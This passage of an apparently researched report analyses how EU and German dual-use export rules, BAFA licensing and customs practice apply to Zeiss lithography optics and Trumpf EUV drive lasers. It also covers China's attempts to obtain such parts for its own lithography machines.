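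A general-purpose mirror blank from a supplier's catalogue is not specially designed for a scanner. Its glass or glass-ceramic, which hardly expands when warm, is also used in telescopes and measuring instruments. Annex I lists one kind of blank, in 3B001.j, a mask blank that must have a multilayer of molybdenum and silicon, meet the SEMI P37 industry standard and be specially designed for EUV lithography. That entry does not cover a bare mirror blank, which has no such coating and never becomes a mask.

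The glass becomes a listed component at some stage between the catalogue block and the finished mirror, but Annex I does not specify which. A blank that Zeiss has ground close to the curve of a particular EUV mirror probably qualifies because it has little other use, while a disc merely cut to a convenient diameter probably does not.

Large, very smooth mirrors can need an export licence whatever their purpose. Entry 6A004 covers aspheric (non-spherical) optics that are more than 400 millimetres across, have a surface roughness below 1 nanometre and are made of a material that expands very little when heated. Some shapes are exempt, but a firm that made large aspheric mirrors of nearly EUV quality could still need licences, even if it sold them only to observatories.

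Zeiss also sells AIMS EUV, a tool that mask makers use to check defects. It lights a small area of an EUV mask as a scanner would and records the image with a camera, showing whether a flaw would appear on the wafer. The tool has EUV light and multilayer mirrors, but it exposes no wafers, and 3B001.f.1 covers only equipment "for wafer processing". The 2025 list therefore did not control its mirrors either, since they were components of an unlisted machine. Entry 3B002, for test equipment, did not apply because it covers only tests on semiconductor devices, specifically measurements on certain microwave transistors and amplifiers, and a mask is not a semiconductor device.

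Germany thus controls most EUV mirrors only through the entry for scanners, so removing that entry would end the controls on those mirrors.

### Why the DUV lenses came later

Immersion scanners use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so they miss the first test in 3B001.f.1 by a hair and must depend on the second. The formula in that entry sets the factor $k$ at 0.35. For an immersion scanner with a numerical aperture of 1.35, it gives:

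$$\frac{0.35 \times 193\ \text{nm}}{1.35} \approx 50\ \text{nm}$$

This is above the 45-nanometre limit, so the old entry did not cover the machine or its lenses. Reaching 45 nanometres would require an aperture of about 1.5, but the aperture of a system that uses water cannot exceed 1.44, the refractive index of water at this wavelength. By this formula, no water-immersion scanner could have qualified, although chipmakers were using such scanners to make 7-nanometre-class chips.

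The 2025 update added a second entry, 3B501.f, with $k$ at 0.25:

$$\frac{0.25 \times 193\ \text{nm}}{1.35} \approx 36\ \text{nm}$$

Only the assumed value of $k$ has changed; the scanner is the same. A chipmaker can achieve a $k$ of roughly 0.35 without much difficulty, while 0.25 is the physical limit. Neither value accounts for exposing a layer several times. The new entry partly compensates by adding the Dutch overlay test, which has a limit of 1.50 nanometres.

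The heading of 3B501 also covers specially designed components, so Zeiss's lenses for the NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners joined the EU list on 15 November 2025. Lenses for the NXT:1970i and 1980i did not, because those scanners remain only on the Dutch national list. Lenses for dry scanners also stayed off, because those scanners do not meet the 45-nanometre test even with $k$ at 0.25.

The overlay test suits whole scanners much better than lenses, because overlay is a property of the complete machine. It depends on the stages, sensors and control software as well as the optics, so ASML can improve it from one model to the next without a new lens. Two scanners could therefore share a lens design and still fall on opposite sides of the limit.

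A German exporter might want to sell such a shared lens outside the EU as a spare for the older model. If "specially designed" refers to the engineers' intent, whether the lens is listed depends on which scanner came first. If it refers to what the lens can do, the lens is listed wherever it ends up. The American definition has a rule for parts shared by listed and unlisted products, but the EU has none, so BAFA would have to decide. The question seldom comes up while Zeiss ships lenses to Veldhoven for known models, but it would matter much more for spares.

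### The drive laser

The list covers Trumpf's drive laser in more than one way. As a component of an EUV scanner, the laser falls under the heading of 3B001. Trumpf designs the whole unit to hit droplets of tin, for one customer. The case is still slightly less obvious than for the mirrors, because the laser emits infrared light and stands apart from the scanner, connected by a long pipe, so a lawyer might call it factory equipment. Annex I also links excimer lasers, which provide the light in DUV scanners, to 3B001 if they are specially designed for lithography. It has no such reference for carbon dioxide lasers like Trumpf's, perhaps because the drafters were thinking of DUV.

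The other route is entry 6A005, which lists lasers by performance rather than design, with separate limits for each type. A carbon dioxide laser with pulses of 10 microseconds or shorter needs a licence if its average power exceeds 2.5 kilowatts or a single pulse carries more than 5 joules. The drive laser's pulses stay well below the energy limit, but its average power is sixteen times the power limit, so it needs a licence.

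A third entry, 6A205, comes from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Pulsed carbon dioxide lasers interest nuclear regulators because they can help to enrich uranium. After a device has shifted their light to a longer wavelength, around 16 micrometres, it can excite gas molecules that contain uranium-235 while leaving most of the others alone. Here a laser has to meet every condition:

| Property | Drive laser | 6A005 (short pulses; either limit is enough) | 6A205 (all conditions together) |
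|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 10,600 nm | no limit | 9,000 to 11,000 nm |
| Pulses per second | 50,000 | no limit | more than 250 |
| Average power | 40,000 W | more than 2,500 W | more than 500 W |
| Pulse length | tens of nanoseconds | 10 microseconds or less | less than 200 nanoseconds |
| Energy per pulse | about 0.8 J | more than 5 J | no limit |

The drive laser meets all four conditions of the nuclear entry, 6A205, but that entry covers only what 6A005 leaves out, so the complete laser belongs under 6A005. The nuclear entry is more useful when the laser is sold in parts, because it also covers amplifiers and oscillators. One of Trumpf's four power amplifiers, sold separately, could well exceed 500 watts and so need a licence by itself. The preamplifier, at about 100 watts, and the seed lasers, at a few watts, fall below that threshold and need a licence only if they count as specially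 designed components of a scanner.

The laser would still be controlled if it were exported inside a larger product, such as a complete tin-plasma light source that a laboratory orders without a scanner. Such a source is not wafer-exposure equipment, but a general note to Annex I extends control to an unlisted product if a listed component is its principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it. It would be hard to argue that the laser is not the principal element of a tin-plasma source.

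Most of Trumpf's other carbon dioxide lasers fall below these limits. A laser for cutting sheet metal typically emits a continuous beam of a few kilowatts, below the 15-kilowatt threshold for such beams. The limits are also old. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, which has no legal force, records new figures for laser diodes but only editorial changes to the rest of 6A005 and no changes to 6A205. Nobody had to add Trumpf's EUV drive lasers to the list, because they were powerful enough to be covered by rules written for other purposes.

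This makes the control on the laser more robust than the one on the mirrors. BAFA can tell whether a laser is controlled by measuring its power, without establishing what it is for or whether the buyer owns anything resembling a scanner.

### Software and know-how

Annex I has separate entries for the instructions for making the mirrors, which a competitor might seek if it could not buy the mirrors themselves. Software is listed under D and technology under E.

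Entry 3D001 covers software specially designed for developing or producing the equipment in 3B. This includes the programs that turn Zeiss's measurements of a mirror into a path for the ion beam, because they are used to make a listed component. Entry 3D002 covers software specially designed for using certain listed equipment, including scanners, so it includes the code that keeps the mirrors aligned during an exposure. The 2025 update added items to both entries. Entry 3D003 covers software that calculates patterns for EUV masks, so it concerns ASML and design-software firms more than Zeiss or Trumpf.

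Entry 3E001 covers technology, or know-how, for developing or producing equipment in 3B, and entries 6E001 and 6E002 do the same for the listed lasers. Sending a file abroad counts as an export, as does reading its contents aloud over the telephone. Since November 2025 the definition of technical data has expressly included algorithms. This matters for mirror-making, where much of the skill lies in working out from thousands of measurements where to remove the next few atoms.

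Under Annex I, these entries cover only technology that is "required", meaning the portion peculiarly responsible for the listed performance, characteristics or functions. The recipe for a coating that reflects 13.5-nanometre light clearly qualifies. Polishing methods also seem to qualify, because the entry describes equipment that aligns and exposes wafers, and no EUV machine could do this usefully with rough mirrors. But an exporter who wanted to share a polishing method could argue that the listed characteristic of an EUV scanner is just its wavelength, and that a scanner with badly polished mirrors would still use 13.5-nanometre light.

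Annex I does not control information in the public domain, basic scientific research or the minimum information required for a patent application. Anyone, including an engineer in Shanghai, can therefore read Trumpf's patent on isolating amplifier stages. 3E001 covers know-how for development and production but not for operating or repairing a scanner, although software for those purposes falls under 3D002. A repair manual could still need a licence if it revealed how Zeiss makes the part.

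### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 15 November 2025 update to the EU control list affected Zeiss and Trumpf mainly by adding the lenses for the more advanced immersion scanners. Older entries already covered EUV mirrors and drive lasers, so the update did not change their status.

The new entry 3B501.f caused some confusion about EUV because it repeated the test for light shorter than 193 nanometres, so an EUV scanner fell under both 3B501 and 3B001. On 9 February 2026 the Commission replaced the repeated line with the words "not used" (European Commission, *Corrección de errores del Reglamento Delegado (UE) 2025/2003 de la Comisión*, 2026, Spanish version). EUV scanners and their German mirrors now come under 3B001 alone. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on 3B001, so Japan, South Korea and the United States have undertaken to control the same items. The Wassenaar members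 have not agreed on the controls for lenses in 3B501. Their consensus rule, which allows Russia to block additions, also prevents any single state from having the EUV entry removed.

The next update took most of a year. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) links the draft to meetings of the Council's working party on dual-use goods on 27 January and 21 April. The Commission announced the update on 14 September. It appeared in the Official Journal as Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 on 19 November and took effect the next day.

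According to AEB, the regulation extends 3B501 to equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for EUV lithography, for EUV masks and for cleaning single wafers. The Brussels Times describes the mask equipment as being for developing and inspecting EUV masks. Neither account mentions mirrors, lenses or lasers. "Equipment for EUV lithography" presumably refers to machines that work alongside the scanner, such as those that coat wafers with light-sensitive resist, because the scanner was already on the list. As long as 3B501 keeps its 2025 heading, it also covers the specially designed parts of every machine added to it, even if the additions don't name those parts.

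Among German products, the 2026 update is most likely to affect Zeiss's mask tool. If the tool counts as inspection equipment, it and the EUV mirrors inside it now need a licence to leave the EU. However, the industry uses "inspection" for machines that scan a whole mask for unknown defects. Zeiss's tool takes a closer look at defects that another machine has already found, which mask makers call "review", so a narrowly worded entry could exclude it.

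## What Germany can block, and how BAFA decides

BAFA can refuse a licence only when a shipment needs one. Annex I covers nearly all the EUV parts that Zeiss and Trumpf make, but whether a shipment of a listed part needs a licence, and whether Germany issues it, depends on where the part is going and who sold it to the recipient. Most German EUV parts go to Veldhoven, and those shipments don't need a licence.

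### Exports and transfers

Article 3 of the European Union's dual-use regulation requires a licence to export any Annex I item, whatever the destination. Shipments between member states count as transfers rather than exports, and under Article 11 nearly all of them need no licence. One exception is for goods in Annex IV, a much shorter list of especially sensitive items, including some nuclear and missile goods, which need a licence even within the EU. Annex IV does not include lithography equipment or lasers like Trumpf's.

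The other exception is meant to stop an exporter from avoiding a strict licensing office by sending goods through a neighbouring country. A member state may require a licence for a transfer if all of these conditions hold:

- the sender or the authority knows that the goods will end up outside the EU;
- a direct export to that destination would need a licence, and no general or global licence already covers it;
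- nobody will process or work on the goods in the member state that receives them.

A mirror that ASML builds into a scanner fails the last condition. EU customs law defines processing as substantial work that produces a new product or marks an important stage of manufacture, and assembling an EUV scanner plainly meets that definition. Germany therefore could not use this exception to license mirrors bound for Veldhoven, even if it knew the finished scanner would go to Taiwan.

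Germany has also used only part of the power that Article 11 offers. The European Union's *Information Note* (2026), which collects member states' measures under the regulation, lists section 11 of Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance as the German version of the exception. According to BAFA's *Brief Outline on Export Controls*, an older guide written under the previous EU regulation, section 11 applies to goods on Germany's own national list and to some unlisted goods for nuclear plants. It exempts goods that will be processed in the other member state and deliveries worth €5,000 or less. This description does not include Annex I goods. Germany Trade & Invest's *Grundlagen der Exportkontrolle* (2025), slides by the BAFA official Thomas Barowski, likewise states that transfers of listed dual-use goods are free in principle, apart from those in Annex IV.

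A mirror that passes through the Netherlands still needs a licence to leave the EU, but a Dutch office decides whether to grant it. Germany requires only that the sender's commercial papers state that the goods are subject to control if they leave the EU.

### Whose licence it is

Under Article 12, an exporter applies in the member state where it is established, even if the goods are somewhere else. The exporter is usually the firm that holds the contract with the foreign recipient and has the power to send the goods out of the EU, whether or not it made them. If ASML buys a mirror from Zeiss and resells it to a chipmaker in Taiwan, ASML is the exporter and the Dutch authorities decide, even if the mirror has never been in the Netherlands. If the right to dispose of the goods belongs to a firm outside the EU, the EU party to the contract counts as the exporter. If ASML's Taiwanese subsidiary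 bought the mirror directly from Zeiss, Zeiss would be the exporter and would apply to BAFA.

Under Article 14, when a firm applies in one member state to export goods located in another, the licensing authority must consult the state where the goods are. That state has 10 working days to object and can ask for more time in exceptional cases, up to 30 working days. An objection binds the licensing state, and a state that does not reply counts as consenting. This right to object is Germany's strongest power over exports by ASML, but it applies only to applications for individual licences, which cover one recipient. It also does not apply to exports to a short list of close partners that includes the United States and Japan but not Taiwan or China.

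Germany has much less power over complete scanners, even though they contain German mirrors, because the Netherlands licenses their export. A member state that thinks an export could harm its essential security interests can ask the licensing state to refuse a licence or revoke one already granted. The two governments then consult for up to 10 working days, after which the licensing state can still allow the export.

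### Goods that are not on the list

Article 4, the catch-all control, lets an authority require a licence for an unlisted dual-use item by telling the exporter that the item may serve one of these purposes:

- making or using chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles to carry them;
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo;
- repairing or completing military goods that somebody exported from the EU illegally.

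According to BAFA's outline, the office does this by writing to the exporter about a specific transaction. An exporter who already knows of such a purpose must tell BAFA, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may go further and require a licence whenever an exporter has grounds for suspicion. According to the European Union's note, fifteen have done so nationwide, but Germany and the Netherlands have not. A German firm that only has doubts about a customer therefore has no duty under this article to apply for a licence.

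The definition of military end use is broad enough to include chipmaking. It covers production and test equipment, and components for it, used to develop or make military goods. The equipment need only serve that purpose "in part", so equipment for a factory that mainly makes phone chips could still qualify if the factory also makes chips for missiles. BAFA would need some evidence of the military work, though, and the fact that advanced chips have military uses is probably not enough.

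Germany also has a national list of additional goods under Article 9. The Bundesregierung's *Einundzwanzigste Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (2024) extended this list to emerging technologies. The list includes some chip equipment, such as dry-etching tools, but no lithography optics or drive lasers.

Article 10 lets one member state use another's control list. If the Netherlands requires a licence for an item on its published national list, BAFA can require one for the same item by informing a German exporter that the item may be used in a way that endangers public security. This matters for the lenses of ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i scanners, which only the Dutch list covers. If Zeiss wanted to sell such a lens directly to a Chinese factory, BAFA could require it to apply for a licence without any change to German law. Article 10 requires neither an arms embargo nor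 a military buyer, so for chip equipment it is probably more useful to Germany than the catch-all.

Finally, section 6 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act gives the government an emergency power to restrict a single transaction, or order somebody to act, to avert a specific danger to Germany's essential security interests, its public order, its foreign relations or the peaceful coexistence of nations. In April 2022, the economy ministry used section 6 to place Gazprom Germania, the German subsidiary of the Russian gas company, under state trusteeship. A section 6 order lapses after six months unless the government replaces it with an ordinance.

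As written, section 6 could apply even to a mirror bound for Veldhoven, because the Act counts trade with other EU countries as foreign trade. But EU law takes precedence over the Act, and the EU treaties forbid export restrictions between member states unless a ground such as public security justifies them. Germany would have to explain why a delivery to an allied country that itself licenses exports of the finished machine endangered German security. A court would probably be hard to persuade, but it might take more than six months to rule.

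### Whether China counts as an embargoed country

The catch-all for military end uses applies only to countries under an arms embargo, so whether it covers China depends on the legal form of the EU's embargo. European leaders announced that embargo in a political declaration in June 1989, after the Chinese army had killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. The dual-use regulation counts only embargoes imposed by a decision or common position of the Council, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. The 1989 declaration came from the European Council, the meeting of heads of government, which is a different body from the Council, and common positions did not yet exist.

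Read literally, the definition leaves China out. A government could argue that the regulation was surely meant to cover the EU's best-known arms embargo, but lawmakers did not add the declaration when they rewrote the regulation in 2021.

Germany normally implements arms embargoes through its Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance or an EU regulation. For China, Germany Trade & Invest's slides describe the method as "administrative Umsetzung" (administrative implementation). That means BAFA turns down weapons exports when it decides on licence applications, without a separate ban in the ordinance. The slides do not mention the catch-all in this context. SPECTARIS's *Processing Times for Export Licenses* describes a German general licence for spare parts of military goods that excludes the countries on the ordinance's embargo list and, separately, China by name. China is evidently not on that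 list, though this does not settle how BAFA reads the EU definition.

The same doubt affects General Licence 41. According to SPECTARIS, the trade association for Germany's optics, photonics and medical technology industries, this licence lets firms export listed spare parts without applying, to any country that is not under an arms embargo as the EU regulation defines it. If China falls outside that definition, BAFA loses the military catch-all for Chinese buyers, and German firms gain a simpler way to send them spares. However, BAFA or an EU general licence must have authorised the original machine's export, by the same exporter or its corporate group, within the past five years, and the spares may be worth no more than a quarter of the machine's value. Zeiss could not use the licence for parts of an ASML scanner, because the Dutch government licensed the scanner and ASML is not part of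 the Zeiss group.

For listed parts the embargo question hardly matters. BAFA must approve their export anyway and can consider a buyer's military ties when it does.

### Six test shipments

These rules give Germany very different degrees of control over shipments that may look much alike on a loading dock.

| Shipment | Who licenses it | Can Germany refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror to Veldhoven for assembly | Nobody | No, unless a section 6 order survived a challenge under EU law |
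| Spare mirror from Germany to Taiwan, on ASML's order | The Netherlands | Yes, by objecting in time, if ASML applies for an individual licence |
| Drive laser to ASML in California | Nobody case by case, because an EU general licence covers it | Only in unusual circumstances |
| Lens part to a Chinese toolmaker | BAFA, if the part is listed | Yes if listed; otherwise only under one of the powers over unlisted goods |
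| Zeiss mask tool to a Chinese chipmaker | BAFA, if the 2026 list covers the tool | Yes if listed; otherwise as for an unlisted lens part |
| Engineer's advice given in China | Usually nobody | Only if BAFA links it to weapons or a military end use, or by a section 6 order |

The shipment of Zeiss mirrors to Veldhoven matters most to ASML's production, and it is the one Germany controls least. Zeiss needs no permission to send the mirrors, and BAFA has no regular occasion to review the shipment.

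**The spare mirror to Taiwan** could be identical, but it leaves the EU directly from Germany. ASML sells it to the chipmaker and arranges the shipment, so ASML applies for the licence in the Netherlands. The Dutch authorities must then consult Germany, which can block the licence by objecting within the deadline. ASML could lawfully avoid this consultation in two ways. It could move the mirror to Veldhoven before applying, since Annex I goods cross the Dutch border freely and the consultation covers only goods in another member state. Or it could use a global licence, which covers a category of goods and several recipients and does not trigger the consultation. Germany can therefore block the export only if ASML chooses to ship the mirror directly from Germany without a global licence.

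If Zeiss instead held the contract with the Taiwanese chipmaker, it would need a BAFA licence to export the mirror, even through the Netherlands, and BAFA could refuse.

**The drive laser** might go to California, to ASML's San Diego site, formerly Cymer's. If Trumpf sells the laser to ASML's American subsidiary, Trumpf is the exporter. It does not have to apply for a licence, because the European Union's general licence EU001 covers exports of most Annex I items to a group of partner countries that includes the United States. The authorities publish a general licence in advance, and any exporter who meets its conditions may use it. Trumpf would register with BAFA within 30 days of its first such export and enter a code in the customs declaration. BAFA could bar Trumpf from using EU001 only on a reasonable suspicion that the firm could not comply with the licence or with export control law,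 so it could not do so out of displeasure with American policy. If ASML in Veldhoven were the exporter, it could also use EU001, and the Dutch would not have to consult Berlin.

BAFA has its clearest authority over the sale of a lens part to a Chinese toolmaker. If the part is listed, it needs an individual licence, which BAFA can refuse. If it is unlisted, as a part for a dry scanner probably is, BAFA would have to show a link to weapons, find the part on another member state's list, or ask the government for a section 6 order. A toolmaker that buys simple parts from several suppliers might never need a part that requires a German licence.

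**The mask tool** needs a licence from BAFA if the November 2026 entry for EUV mask equipment covers it. If the entry does not cover it, BAFA would still have good reason to look closely at the order. ASML has never delivered an EUV scanner to China, so a Chinese chipmaker that ordered a machine for checking EUV masks would presumably be working on an EUV scanner or expecting one from another supplier. That alone would not establish a military end use.

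**Advice given in person** is the largest gap in the controls. A Zeiss engineer needs a licence to email a listed coating recipe to Shanghai or carry it there on a laptop. If the engineer flies to China and explains the recipe in person from memory, the EU regulation treats the conversation as technical assistance, which Article 8 controls far more loosely. The engineer then needs a licence only if BAFA has said that the equipment may serve one of the purposes in the catch-all, and must notify BAFA if he or she already knows of such a purpose. Advice to a civilian toolmaker usually meets neither condition.

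Article 8 also exempts the minimum help needed to install, run, maintain or repair equipment that the EU exporter had a licence to ship. Member states may extend the article to unlisted equipment and to cases of mere suspicion, but Germany has done neither. According to BAFA's outline, the German rules on technical assistance also bind German citizens who live abroad. They would still apply to a German optics specialist who moved to Shanghai, but only to assistance related to weapons and military uses. A confidentiality clause in the specialist's contract may protect more of Zeiss's knowledge than German export law does.

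### From application to decision

When a part does need a German licence, the exporter applies through BAFA's online portal, ELAN-K2. The firm must name a person responsible for exports, who has to be a member of its management and answers for its compliance. Germany Trade & Invest's slides list what an applicant should send:

- technical documents on the goods;
- extracts from the contract, with the relevant passages marked;
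- a profile of every company involved, or a printout from its website;
- the delivery route and the names of the carriers;
- an end-use statement.

In the end-use statement, the buyer declares what it will do with the goods and where they will stay. The regulation requires one for every individual licence unless the authority grants an exemption. BAFA can compare the statement with the other papers, and the slides advise applicants to explain anything unusual or contradictory in a covering letter. But the statement's reliability depends on the buyer's honesty. BAFA cannot easily verify what a Chinese toolmaker does with a lens, and German officials have no right to inspect a Chinese factory without China's consent.

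The slides then show the application going from BAFA to the "Ressorts", the federal ministries. BAFA, an agency under the economy ministry, decides routine cases itself and refers politically sensitive ones to the ministry. The Foreign Office and other ministries can also give their views on those cases. The final letter still comes from BAFA, so an outsider cannot tell whether an official at its Eschborn headquarters or a minister in Berlin made the decision.

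BAFA's individual and global licences normally last up to two years. A maximum-value licence is a type of individual licence that allows deliveries up to an agreed total. Global licences are for firms that ship often and have an internal compliance programme for checking customers and uses. Germany also has thirteen national general licences for dual-use goods. Number 37 covers certain goods going to countries such as South Korea and Singapore, so Zeiss might not have to apply for a licence to ship a mirror to a factory in South Korea, even if it would have to apply to ship the same mirror to a factory in Taiwan.

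Firms whose goods probably need no licence can ask BAFA to confirm this in a *Nullbescheid*, sometimes translated as "blank notice". Customs officers accept it as evidence that the goods may leave. This matters because exporting a listed item without a licence is a crime in Germany, punishable by up to five years in prison. Since September 2023 the notices have been valid for two years, but a change in the law can make them out of date sooner. Barowski's slides include this warning about new sanctions, and it presumably applies to list updates too. For example, a notice that cleared a mask tool in the summer of 2026 would be little help if the tool was added to Annex I that November.

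Article 15 requires the authorities to consider all relevant factors, including the state's commitments in international export control groups, sanctions, national foreign and security policy, the intended use, and the risk that the buyer will pass the goods on. This gives BAFA broad discretion. It does not have to prove that a particular lens will end up in a weapons programme, as it more or less would under the catch-all. It could refuse because advanced Chinese chip production threatens German security in general. It would struggle to justify refusing merely to protect German or Dutch firms from competition, because the article concerns security and international commitments. The two motives can be hard to tell apart with a technology as commercially valuable as lithography.

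BAFA can also suspend, change or revoke a licence after granting it. A firm that is refused a licence can file an objection with BAFA and then sue in the administrative court in Frankfurt, but courts tend to defer to the government on questions of foreign policy.

When BAFA refuses a licence, it notifies the other member states and the Commission. Another member state that receives an application for what appears to be the same deal must consult BAFA before granting it. It can still approve the export, but must then explain its decision to the other member states and the Commission. A Chinese buyer turned away by BAFA therefore could not easily get the same part through Vienna or Prague without the authorities there learning of the refusal, but they could still choose to approve the sale.

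### Delay without refusal

The best-documented episode in Germany's treatment of chip equipment for China was a customs delay, with no new rule and no known refusal. In July 2023 the German government published a strategy urging companies to depend less on China. In October, Suess MicroTec, a Bavarian maker of chip equipment, cut its sales forecast for the second time in three months. Burger and Hübner (2023) reported for Reuters that deliveries worth €23.5 million were stuck at customs. Suess said the rules had not changed but customs had inspected far more closely since August. The company's shares fell by more than a tenth on each of two consecutive days.

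Suess's chief executive, Burkhardt Frick, told Reuters that customs officers were passing more cases to BAFA, which took two to five months to process them and had not rejected any. He was describing only his own company's experience, and BAFA did not immediately respond to Reuters. A German customs spokesperson said the agency could not confirm the companies' account and that its inspections were always targeted. Still, Suess had little reason to invent a delay that cost it so much of its market value, and other firms described something similar. Trumpf said authorities were reviewing its high-tech exports to China, including lasers, "more thoroughly than in previous years". Trumpf sells many kinds of laser, and nothing in its statement suggests it meant the drive laser for EUV.

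Not every company had this experience. The wafer maker Siltronic said it could meet customs' requirements. Aixtron, which makes equipment for depositing semiconductor layers, had satisfied customs earlier that year by modifying its machines so that customers could not use them to make parts for 5G networks or radar. This suggests that officials cared about specific uses and were willing to negotiate over them. A similar change would be difficult for Zeiss or Trumpf, because an EUV mirror could not work without the features that worry governments.

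A long delay can have some of the same effects as a refusal. A Chinese customer may buy a Japanese machine if the German one is months late, and the German government never has to defend a decision in court or in Beijing. The company loses the sale and may not even learn the reason for the delay, as Frick complained. But delay is a crude way to control technology. It holds up harmless goods along with dangerous ones, and a patient buyer still gets the equipment in the end. A state-backed Chinese lithography project would be willing to wait, since its alternative to a German part may be years of development.

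BAFA was also slow to process applications for countries other than China. SPECTARIS surveyed its members in July and August 2023 and found that BAFA took six to eight months on average, with some firms waiting more than a year. Three-quarters of the respondents had lost orders because of the delays, and together they had applications worth about €150 million pending. The association was campaigning for faster licences, and companies with complaints were more likely to answer, so the average may be too high. But the federal government had also told parliament that many cases took more than half a year. It blamed extra work created by Russia's invasion of Ukraine and an energy relief programme that BAFA had to run. Adding 23 posts had not solved the problem.

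From September 2023 to January 2025, the economy ministry and BAFA introduced four packages of simplifications. These created new general licences, let BAFA decide more cases without the ministry, and allowed digital documents and signatures. Most of the relief was for exports to partner countries, which no longer needed individual review. This may have freed officials to handle other applications sooner, but SPECTARIS expected decisions on China to remain slow because politicians were involved. In July 2024 it was still asking the ministry for a faster procedure for cheap spare parts and a database to identify repeat applications. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised in its coalition agreement to speed BAFA up. SPECTARIS gives no average for the years after 2023, so it is hard to say how much these changes helped.

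Neither SPECTARIS nor Burger and Hübner give totals for licences that BAFA granted or refused for China, so Frick's remark does not show that Germany never refuses chip equipment to Chinese buyers. Refusal counts would also be an imperfect measure, because firms often sound out BAFA before they apply and drop deals that seem hopeless. If a firm withdraws an application after eight months without an answer, that does not count as a refusal either.

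### What is not public about Zeiss and Trumpf

BAFA does not publish its decisions on individual companies, and EU member states share their refusal notices through a confidential system. The public record does not show whether Zeiss or Trumpf has ever applied for a licence to send an EUV part to China, or whether BAFA has ever refused one. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to export its EUV scanners to China, so their absence there is not evidence either way.

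The licences the two firms hold and the conditions BAFA has attached to them are also not public. ASML has not disclosed whether it sends German spares to Asia under individual or global Dutch licences, so outsiders cannot tell how often Berlin gets the chance to object to an ASML shipment. No objection is publicly known.

Suess's troubles became public because it is a listed company and had to warn its shareholders. Neither Trumpf nor Zeiss SMT is listed, so neither would have public shareholders to warn if BAFA delayed a mirror or laser bound for China.

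## German parts in China's own lithography machines

BAFA can hold up a Chinese lithography project only if the project needs something that has yet to leave Germany. China has four ways to get a part or do without it:

- buy it from the maker, under licence where the law requires one;
- buy it used, from somebody who already owns it;
- hire people who know how it works, or steal the designs;
- make a substitute at home.

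Most of the German lithography optics in China arrived through ordinary purchases of complete DUV scanners, each of which has a Zeiss lens. China still accounted for roughly 16% of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). ASML has never sold China an EUV scanner, so for EUV China has had to rely on used parts, recruited engineers and its own substitutes, and its largest known project combines all three.

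### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025, Reuters revealed that a team of former ASML engineers in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had built a machine that generates EUV light. Daily Sabah carries the full investigation as *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The machine, finished in early 2025, fills almost a whole factory floor because the team failed to match the size of ASML's scanner and made theirs many times larger to get more power. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that the machine runs but has not yet produced a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

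Generating the light is an early step. The machine must also project a sharp pattern onto a wafer, align each layer with the one beneath, and do both for months without long stoppages. Reuters does not report that the prototype has done any of this.

The team has salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies that hide the final buyer. Two sources said the prototype also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. Banks regularly auction used equipment, and Reuters found that older ASML lithography equipment had sold at auction in China as recently as October 2025. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from DUV and EUV machines. A camera films each desk, and the graduates earn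 a bonus when they succeed.

The older ASML machines were probably DUV scanners, since those are the only kind ASML has sold in China. A DUV scanner could supply useful sensors, motors and positioning equipment, but its Zeiss lens would not work in an EUV machine because glass absorbs EUV light.

The prototype trails ASML's scanners mainly because of its optics, according to Reuters's sources, who said the team had trouble getting anything comparable to Zeiss's systems. This implies that the machine lacks a complete set of Zeiss EUV mirrors, though the team may have obtained individual ones. Zeiss declined to comment. The state-run Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics (CIOMP) worked out how to feed EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. Reuters's investigation does not mention Trumpf or identify the type of laser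 the prototype uses.

The recruited engineers mattered more than any part. The sources said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, many of whom were born in China and had recently retired from the company. A recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered help to buy a home and signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit received an identity card in a false name and then recognised former colleagues who were also working under aliases. Lawsuits have been of limited use to ASML against people who take its secrets to China. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer, who filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, still operates in Beijing with government support.

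Reuters describes no recruits from Zeiss or Trumpf, which may help explain why the optics are the weak point. ASML designs the scanner and buys the mirrors, so its former engineers know what the mirrors must do but not necessarily how to polish them. Most of the people who know how work in Oberkochen. Hiring a few of them could help the project more than getting more used parts, and German export law does little to stop them from giving advice in person.

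Nobody has reported a working chip from the prototype since. In July 2026, the Reuters report in The Straits Times still described it as years from production. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) described "an EUV prototype with no chips" in August, and *Ist die Stellung von Zeiss auf dem Weltmarkt durch China gefährdet?* (Köhler, 2026), from a newspaper published near Oberkochen, found the same in late September. In October, Huawei's consumer business chairman, Richard Yu, confirmed that China is developing EUV lithography, but WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports no timetable.

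### Zeiss lenses in a Chinese DUV scanner

China has got much further with DUV immersion than with EUV, and the evidence of German parts in its DUV machines is more direct. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai equipment maker, uses Zeiss projection lenses in its scanners. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) summarises the account. Zeiss told the newspaper that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The newspaper's sources said such lenses might be available on China's secondary market.

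According to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Financial Times based its report on several people familiar with the matter. Nobody has published a photograph of the lens, a serial number or a shipping record. If the report is right, it has at least four possible explanations.

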